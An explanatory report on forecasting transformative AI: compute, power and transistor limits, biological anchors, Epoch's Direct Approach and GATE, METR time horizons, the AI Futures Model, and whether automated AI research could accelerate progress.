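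A rough calculation suggests that power would become a serious limit in the long build-out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 while its power capacity tripled annually, so computing power per watt improved by about a third each year. If that continued for ten years, each watt would support 18 times as much computing. The early plateau would then need about 100 gigawatts in 2036, roughly 3% of today's supply. The long build-out would need nearly 1,000 gigawatts, more than a quarter of today's supply. Utilities could not add that much by connecting data centers to existing grids, so companies would have to build power plants on a huge scale, which is possible in ten years but would add to the cost and invite public opposition.

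### Moving data within a training run

Adding chips doesn't always make a larger training run possible. Each update to the weights depends on the one before, so the updates must happen in sequence. Within each update, the chips must exchange partial results for every layer of the network. With more chips, each does less arithmetic, but signals still take time to travel, so eventually the chips spend most of their time waiting for each other's results.

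Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated in 2024 that these delays start to waste a lot of hardware when a three-month training run exceeds about 10²⁸ FLOP, and that a run above about 10³¹ FLOP is infeasible even if most of the hardware sits idle. Nesov put the largest pretraining runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If runs keep growing four- or fivefold a year, they will pass the first limit in 2028 and reach the second in 2032 or 2033. In the long build-out, the largest run would reach the second limit around 2042 if it used a fixed share of the industry's compute.

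Faster links between chips would raise both limits. So would processing more examples per update or using wider networks with fewer layers, if the models still learn well. Much of reinforcement learning also avoids the problem, because thousands of machines can work on separate attempts and exchange results only occasionally. The limits could therefore push developers away from ever larger pretraining runs before stopping growth in compute.

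### The energy limits of transistors

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, more than 200 million times smaller. An arithmetic operation involves many bits, but the gap is still very large after allowing for that.

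Today's transistors, known as CMOS, will stop becoming more efficient long before they reach that minimum, because they lose energy when they switch, when they send signals along wires and when current leaks through them. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated from these losses that CMOS processors could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then. If efficiency improved by a third each year, chips would reach that limit in the early 2040s.

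Chips could keep getting cheaper after that, but only until electricity made up nearly the whole cost of computing. It now makes up about 9% at the data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that the data center costs $35 billion, with 1.1 gigawatts of power and the computing power of 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per H100, or $10,000 a year if the equipment lasts five years. Electricity adds about $1,000 a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If energy use fell 200-fold and the equipment became free, the total would drop from $11,000 a year to $5, a factor of 2,200. If computing per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year, it would achieve this whole gain by about 2045.

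So the first two rows of the table can't hold until 2056 with present transistors, unless electricity also becomes far cheaper. Both would require a new kind of hardware by the mid-2040s at the latest, and probably sooner, since chips won't become free. Genewein and colleagues mention analog computing, which represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, and neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's sparse electrical pulses. Optical links could reduce the energy chips use to move data. In theory, reversible computing could use less energy than the thermodynamic minimum for erasing information, because it avoids erasing any. None of these has yet competed with ordinary chips at training large models, and a replacement would need its own factories and software before it could lower the price of compute. Without a replacement, the fading case is the most realistic of the three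 for the 2050s.

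## How do forecasters turn computing power into dates?

Forecasts built on compute nearly all follow the same procedure. A forecaster estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires, projects how much will be available each year, and finds the year in which supply reaches the requirement. At a steady rate of growth, the wait is

years = log(required ÷ available) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

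The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the effective compute required, so errors in that requirement shift the date less when compute grows quickly. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a forecaster who sets the requirement 1,000 times too high is only three years off. If it doubles each year, the same error shifts the date by ten years. A forecast for 2029 can therefore be roughly right even with a very poor estimate of the requirement, but a forecast for 2050 needs a better one because growth will probably have slowed by then.

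### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had built such a system, so Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation training would need. A human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) a second, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's learning from birth to age 32 takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. All the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

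Between these extremes, Cotra considered neural networks that do about as much computation per second as a brain but learn as machines do. The requirement then depends on how long the system must work before it finds out whether it did well:

compute = FLOP per second × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

As an illustration, a network that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and needs 10¹³ lessons would require 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP if each lesson lasted 30 seconds, about 3 × 10³³ if it lasted eight hours, and about 3 × 10³⁶ if it lasted a year. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, put most of the total on these networks, and reserved 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors would be enough.

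On the supply side, Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and would buy twice as much every two and a half years. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and its budget would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the computing power needed every two to three years. By 2050, a budget of about $500 billion would buy about 2 × 10³² FLOP. If the halving took three years, that would be equivalent to 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is enough for eight-hour lessons but not for year-long ones. Cotra's median was about 2050.

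Cotra's forecast of physical compute has held up well, but the forecast of algorithmic progress was too low. Cotra's inputs imply a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, a gain of 1.3 to 1.4 times a year. Genewein and colleagues put the real rate at about three times a year. At that rate, the thousandfold gain that Cotra spread over 30 years takes just over six.

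The choice of anchor is more uncertain than any of these inputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2021 that the brain's computation doesn't tell us how much a designed machine needs. His objection also applies to the older brain-based forecasts of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. A new learning algorithm could cut the requirement by any factor, and we can't predict from biology when someone will find it. Cotra's very wide range weakens the objection, but her forecast still depends on the weights, which were a matter of judgment. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040. One reason was that AI able to automate AI research might be transformative by itself, and short lessons might be enough to train it because programming gives quick feedback.

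### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI published its Direct Approach in 2023. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes it as similar to Cotra's model, except that it uses scaling laws to estimate how much computing power is needed. The Direct Approach rests on the premise that if a model can write scientific papers that an expert judge can't tell from real ones, it can do much of the work of science.

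In Hoffmann's formula, the loss above the floor E is also the average evidence that each token gives a perfect judge that a machine wrote the text. As the loss approaches the floor, the judge needs to read more before being sure. People notice this evidence less efficiently than a perfect judge, so Epoch divides the evidence per token by a "slowdown factor", with a median guess of 53. The middle of Epoch's range for the length of text that must pass as human-written is about 21,000 tokens.

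Suppose the judge starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure. The evidence must then add up to ln 9, or 2.2. If a person needs 21,000 tokens, a perfect judge needs 21,000 ÷ 53, or about 400, so the loss above the floor must be

2.2 ÷ 400 = 0.0055

With Epoch's constants, a model trained with the best balance of size and data reaches that loss at about 10³⁴ FLOP. Epoch treats this as an upper bound, because automating reasoning may take less compute than imitating human text so closely. It therefore cuts the nine powers of ten between 10²⁵ and 10³⁴ FLOP by two-sevenths, which lowers the requirement to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

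Nesov estimates that the largest runs of 2026 use 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency each year since 2023, that is equivalent to about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2023 methods. If this effective compute grows tenfold a year, it will reach the requirement in three years.

The slowdown factor is the most uncertain input. Epoch calls it perhaps the most subjective one, and Epoch's guesses range from about 10 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th. Because loss falls so slowly as compute increases, a tenfold change in this factor changes the compute needed about three-million-fold. The compute needed also depends on the choice of scaling law. With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, it falls from about 10³⁴ FLOP to about 10³² before Epoch's adjustment.

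The method also extrapolates the fitted curve at least five powers of ten beyond the training runs used to fit it. At today's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, even a run of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP would need 10 quadrillion tokens, more than 30 times the estimated stock of usable text. Fooling a judge for a given number of tokens is also a better test of style and coherence than of whether the science is true, because a model could write a paper that looks right to the judge but reports an experiment that would fail.

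Epoch's first default settings gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2036. In October 2023 Epoch raised its assumptions for annual growth in spending on training runs, from 34–91% to 146–246%, and for the rate of algorithmic progress. The defaults now give 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and a median of 2029. Epoch says these figures illustrate what extrapolation implies, not its staff's overall view.

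Hadshar shows how much the forecast changes with other inputs. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that spending on the largest training run would grow by 6% to 11% a year. With their inputs for spending and algorithms, the Direct Approach gives a median of 2065 and a 38% chance by 2050. Inputs from the tournament's experts give 2052 and 49%. Growth in spending made the most difference, and the cost of training frontier models has since risen about 3.5-fold a year, so these later dates rest on inputs that have already proved wrong. But the superforecasters also doubted the model itself. When asked directly, they gave a median chance of 3.75% that AI would cause explosive economic growth by 2070, while the model gives 53% with their inputs.

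### Letting the economy respond

The Direct Approach takes growth in spending as given. In reality, spending depends on what AI earns. Epoch's GATE model, released in 2025, makes investment part of the calculation, and it works as a loop:

1. Investment in chips and research raises effective compute.
2. More effective compute lets AI take over more of the tasks in the economy, starting with those that need the least.
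3. Automation raises output.
4. Investors compare the expected returns with the cost of waiting and decide how much to put back into chips, research and other capital.

GATE's user chooses how much effective compute full automation requires, which is what the biological anchors and the Direct Approach were built to estimate. GATE then calculates how the economy would respond. It produces paths for investment, automation and growth rather than a single date.

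The loop can make the dates earlier, because early automation pays for more compute, but it can also delay them. In GATE, building quickly costs more, and the tasks AI can't yet do limit the benefit of automating the rest. If half of all work became free and instant while the other half stayed the same, and neither half could replace the other, output could at most double.

After the computing requirement itself, GATE's weakest assumption is that investors can foresee the payoff from AI. Because of this foresight, at the default settings they put many times more into AI in 2025 than real companies did. Real investors don't know whether full automation will come, and many can't borrow against it. GATE is better read as an estimate of how much investment would be worthwhile if its assumptions were true.

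Epoch notes that extrapolative models can overstate the chance of very late dates compared with models that explain growth from within, such as GATE. This is because a simple extrapolation lets spending stop at an arbitrary ceiling, while in GATE a system close to automating everything attracts whatever money it needs.

### Measuring progress in hours

All these methods estimate how much compute a milestone will require, and nobody can check that estimate until the milestone arrives. METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, lets forecasters extrapolate something they can observe. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

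METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The typical time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its successes. One way to write such a curve is

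chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours and 99% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and a model may finish them in a fraction of the time. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the code might need far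 less. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could share them.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time over the whole period at 196 days, but the horizon has grown much faster since 2024. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026, which is tenfold growth a year.

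Long tasks are scarce and expensive to time, so measurements near the frontier are rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Statistical choices matter less. In a March note, METR (2026) estimates that leaving out the part of each task beyond eight hours would lower the 50% horizon by 10% to 15%.

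Cotra's own forecast shows how hard it is to interpret such data. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after Opus 4.6, she thought that was much too conservative. The November measurement was 27 hours, though on newer and harder tasks, so her January forecast may have been more accurate than her March revision.

### From 27 hours to a year of work

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. Starting from 27 hours, a model needs

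log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) ≈ 6.2 doublings

If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the required doublings, about six, take 22 months and end in the autumn of 2028. If each takes a year, they end in early 2033.

The starting point is as debatable as the pace. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that its times come from a small, biased sample of people. Naam compares the benchmark with work inside AI companies and calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, 33 to 41 times shorter than benchmark trends suggest.

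The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough estimate of the horizon on real research tasks. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. Naam is therefore right that the 80% horizon has hardly moved, but the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as on METR's tasks. Models have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. However, each curve rests on only two points, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

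| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR's tasks) | 3.6 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 27 hours | 7 months | Mid-2030 |
| 27 hours | 12 months | Early 2033 |
| 2.2 hours (OpenAI's research tasks) | 5 months | Late 2030 |

Starting from a horizon 12 times shorter delays the forecast date by only about two years, even with slower doubling. Reliability is the larger problem, because an assistant that fails half the time on year-long projects would be of limited use for most of them.

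These dates don't show what AI will be able to do in 2050. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months for 24 more years, it would double 80 times and exceed the age of the universe many times over. At one doubling a year, it would reach about 226,000 working years. No one can time a person on such a task, and any real project of that size consists of parts that many people do in parallel, so it wouldn't count as one task under METR's rule. The measure probably stops being informative somewhere between a year and a career. A 2,000-hour horizon on well-specified software tasks is also weak evidence of how well AI could control robots or do work whose results nobody can check automatically.

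### What happens if compute slows down

The extrapolation also assumes that whatever drives the trend will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that compute drives the trend, and they derive how the time horizon should respond if growth in compute slows.

Their model has two equations. The horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

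Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a laboratory's research compute, everything on the right-hand side depends on how fast that compute grows. The horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that F is a power law, so

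growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the effect of training compute with algorithms held fixed. Halve the growth rate of compute, and the growth rate of the horizon halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so the multiplier is about 0.89. If compute grew fourfold a year, the horizon would grow 3.4-fold a year and double about every seven months, the same rate METR found for 2019 to 2025.

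To test the power law, they compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too little data for their size. The fit leveled off slightly for the largest models, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

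They then used OpenAI's projections, in which growth in spending slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the leveling off is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

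The same relation can convert the three scenarios for physical compute into horizons. The next table starts from 27 hours in 2026, uses the multiplier of 0.89, and assumes that laboratories' research compute grows at the same rate as the compute the industry can buy each year. The horizons are in working years of 2,000 hours.

| Case | 2036 | 2046 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early plateau | 0.5 | 18 | 630 |
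| Long build-out | 4 | 180 | 8,400 |
| Fading hardware | 1.4 | 5 | 10 |

The simple extrapolation reaches a horizon of one year of work in 2028. Under this theory, that happens in the 2030s in every case, and if hardware stops improving, the horizon in 2056 is about ten years of one person's work. The larger numbers have no clear meaning, for the same reason that the 226,000-year figure has none.

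Recent progress has been faster than the theory allows. Tenfold growth in the horizon would require compute to grow about 13-fold a year, but OpenAI's grew about fourfold in 2024 and 2025. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, suggests the theory could still hold because developers got a temporary boost from moving compute into reinforcement learning, which started from a very low base. On this account, progress should slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizable share of the budget. As of November 2026, METR's figures show no slowdown.

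The other explanation is that AI systems have begun to do some of the research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress is limited by compute for experiments and not by labor, which rules out a feedback loop in software alone. If human researchers matter as well, they find that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That estimate assumes a human workforce growing by 60% a year, not millions of automated researchers. Their forecast holds only until research is automated on something like that scale.

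### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, builds that feedback into its forecasts. Its model begins with the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The forecaster chooses a doubling time and the horizon an AI would need to reach this milestone, and these set the effective compute required. The model then simulates how automated coding, and later AI that is good at choosing experiments, speeds up the growth of effective compute. Further milestones follow from the simulation.

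Three of the group's forecasters publish their own settings. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he had also lowered the horizon he thought necessary, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, a judgment that no measurement could have settled.

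By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder. They added revenue and "coding uplift" as alternatives. Uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it, and a simple version of the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20:

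log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months

This gives May 2028. Starting from the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey gives autumn 2027, and starting from 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, gives spring 2029. The three starting points differ widely in how useful they take AI to be today, but the dates fall within two years of each other because the assumed growth is so fast.

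The full ranges are much wider, and all are conditional on developers going as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters use the same model and data. Halstead and Lifland still left a 10% chance that even automated coding would take until 2050 or 2070.

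In November the group revised its forecasts again after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the assessment that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's entire human research staff, in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

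One of their methods kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and it gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. When they also required the simulations to match a slower pace in May, the dates moved later. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The filtering is the least trustworthy step, because if nearly all of a model's runs failed to predict the present, the few that succeeded may have done so for the wrong reasons, and filtering can't fix a wrong equation. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

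### What the methods share

| Method | What sets the requirement | Most uncertain step | Median at first | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computation in brains and evolution | Which anchor to use | About 2050 | About 2040 (Cotra's own view, 2022) |
| Direct Approach | Text that passes for an expert's | How quickly people detect machine text | 2036 | 2029 |
| GATE | The user's choice | The requirement, then investors' foresight | None | None |
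| AI Futures Model | Time horizon, uplift and revenue | What counts as enough, and the strength of feedback | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) | November 2027 (Kokotajlo, August 2026) |

The AI Futures dates are for an automated coder, a much narrower milestone than the transformative AI of the biological anchors and the Direct Approach. Every revision in the table moved the date earlier, but the AI Futures team has also moved its dates later, and its model began with later dates than the team's original scenario. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, whose 2020 report looked 30 years ahead, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

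Several kinds of forecast have shifted toward earlier dates, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat this shared shift as a stronger signal than any one method gives. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers. The shared shift is a stronger signal only to the extent that the methods are independent, and those based on compute overlap a great deal. They draw on the same estimates of compute and algorithmic progress, and the AI Futures Model was first built on METR's trend. If growth since 2023 has been unusually fast for a temporary reason, the dates from all the compute-based methods will be too early. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate such models against, and little independent testing of the influential ones.

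For 2050, how the forecasts spread probability over time is more informative than their medians. Epoch's default settings give a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, a further 28 points between 2030 and 2050, and only 6 more in the second half of the century. Much of the probability falls before 2030 because effective compute grows by many powers of ten while spending can still rise quickly. Once spending reaches its ceiling, each further power of ten takes much longer. If transformative AI requires even slightly more compute than that early growth can provide, it may therefore arrive decades later, which is why Epoch's 90th percentile is 2084 when its median is 2029.

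## Could AI that does AI research speed progress up?

Most forecasts based on compute assume that algorithms improve at a roughly steady rate. If AI systems do the research, that rate will depend on how good the systems are, and better systems could help build their successors faster. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider whether this could compress years of advances into months. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and OpenAI's Pachocki.

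They concentrate on software because researchers can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes years to design and manufacture. AI already does much of the software work. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

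### When progress accelerates and when it fades

In the simplest growth model, each doubling of total research effort to date yields r doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency then lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers.

Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the one before. If r = 2, each doubling makes the workforce four times as large, so the next one takes half as long. If r = 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.41-fold, so the next doubling takes 1.41 times as long. If r = 1, the work and the workforce both double, so the next doubling takes just as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last.

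| r | First doubling of effort | Fifth doubling | All five | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 28 months | 95 months | 11 times |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 60 months | 32 times |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 7 months | 46 months | 64 times |
| 1.9 | 12 months | 1 month | 25 months | 720 times |

With r below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but more and more slowly. With r above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time, which is 93 months for r = 1.2 and 26 months for r = 1.9. Growth can't actually become infinite, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend it into an S-shaped curve long before that point, but nobody knows where the bend will come.

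### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. If effort doubled every nine months, for example, r would be 9 ÷ 6, or 1.5. They concluded that efficiency has probably grown faster than effort, which would put r above 1.

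Chan's group cites Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They put much of the probability above 1, but their ranges extend below it, and the data on both effort and results are poor. Published estimates of algorithmic progress run from 1.6-fold to tenfold a year. If effort doubles every nine months, those rates would give an r of 0.5 and 2.5.

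The model also treats more efficient AI and more capable AI as the same thing, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out. If a research problem is beyond a system's ability, running a million more copies may not solve it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden's guesses are more moderate than the infinite values the formula can produce. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

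### Experiments need chips

The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use scarce compute. Suppose that labor and experiments matter equally, so that the speed of research is proportional to

√(labor × experiments)

If the number of experiments is fixed, four times as many AI researchers only double the speed of research. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2, and all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are lower. But if better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, the same chips can run four times as many experiments, and the threshold returns to 1.

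The dispute therefore depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion, according to Chan and colleagues. Small experiments can mislead, since some methods, including the transformer, show most of their advantage only at large scale. But researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do so. AI might also waste fewer experiments, since in some tests it has predicted more accurately than people which research ideas would work.

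Training takes time as well as chips, currently three months or more for a large run. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their model, which lowered its estimated chance of a very fast takeoff. Developers could avoid part of the delay by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, or by using more efficient methods to shorten each run. Eth and Davidson think these workarounds could keep progress accelerating, but no one has tested how much they would help.

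### What METR found at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes their caution that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.)

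The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4.

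METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase on the index, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate instead of 1.9 times. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times (1.9 ÷ 1.2) as fast as it would otherwise have been.

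The acceleration may be smaller than it looks, because progress may have been unusually slow earlier and the index covers tasks that are easy to check. New training methods can also speed up progress without any help from AI that does AI research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a 90% acceleration in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

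Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic withheld much of what they would need to estimate r: METR's key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, and its details of bottlenecks and forecasts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other companies go faster too. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

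Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, a day after saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. The statement to investors was partly a forecast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based it on the company's overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current ones.

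### How much faster do researchers work?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve fivefold, so effective compute grows 20-fold. Progress at twice that pace would mean 20², or 400-fold, growth in a year. Compute still supplies a factor of four, so algorithms must supply 100. Their rate of improvement must therefore rise by a factor of

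ln 100 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 2.9

If labor and experiments matter equally and the supply of experiments hasn't changed, labor must become about eight times (2.9²) as productive. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, so Cotra puts the speedup needed today at around tenfold.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls. Those using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

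Measuring output gives a lower estimate. A METR (2026) note from July starts from an eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's researchers produce. If they had spent half their time coding, and coding and other work contribute equally, their total output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes the new code is as good and concise as the old, and it leaves out any speedup in other work.

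Controlled experiments have found far smaller effects, though with older systems. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. The true benefit was probably larger, because developers who expected AI to help them most were less willing to take part.

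Research speeds up while AI is taking over tasks from people, whatever the value of r, so even a real doubling of the pace would not show that r is above 1. The value of r determines what happens once people do only a small share of the work. Chan's group thinks the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but are probably approaching it.

### Beyond human level

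The feedback could continue past human ability. Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI might become more capable than large organizations of people, and several could happen at once.

| Pathway | How ability would grow | Main frictions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models, more data, more computation per question | Data, money, chips and energy |
| New methods | Different designs or ways of learning | Nobody can schedule a breakthrough |
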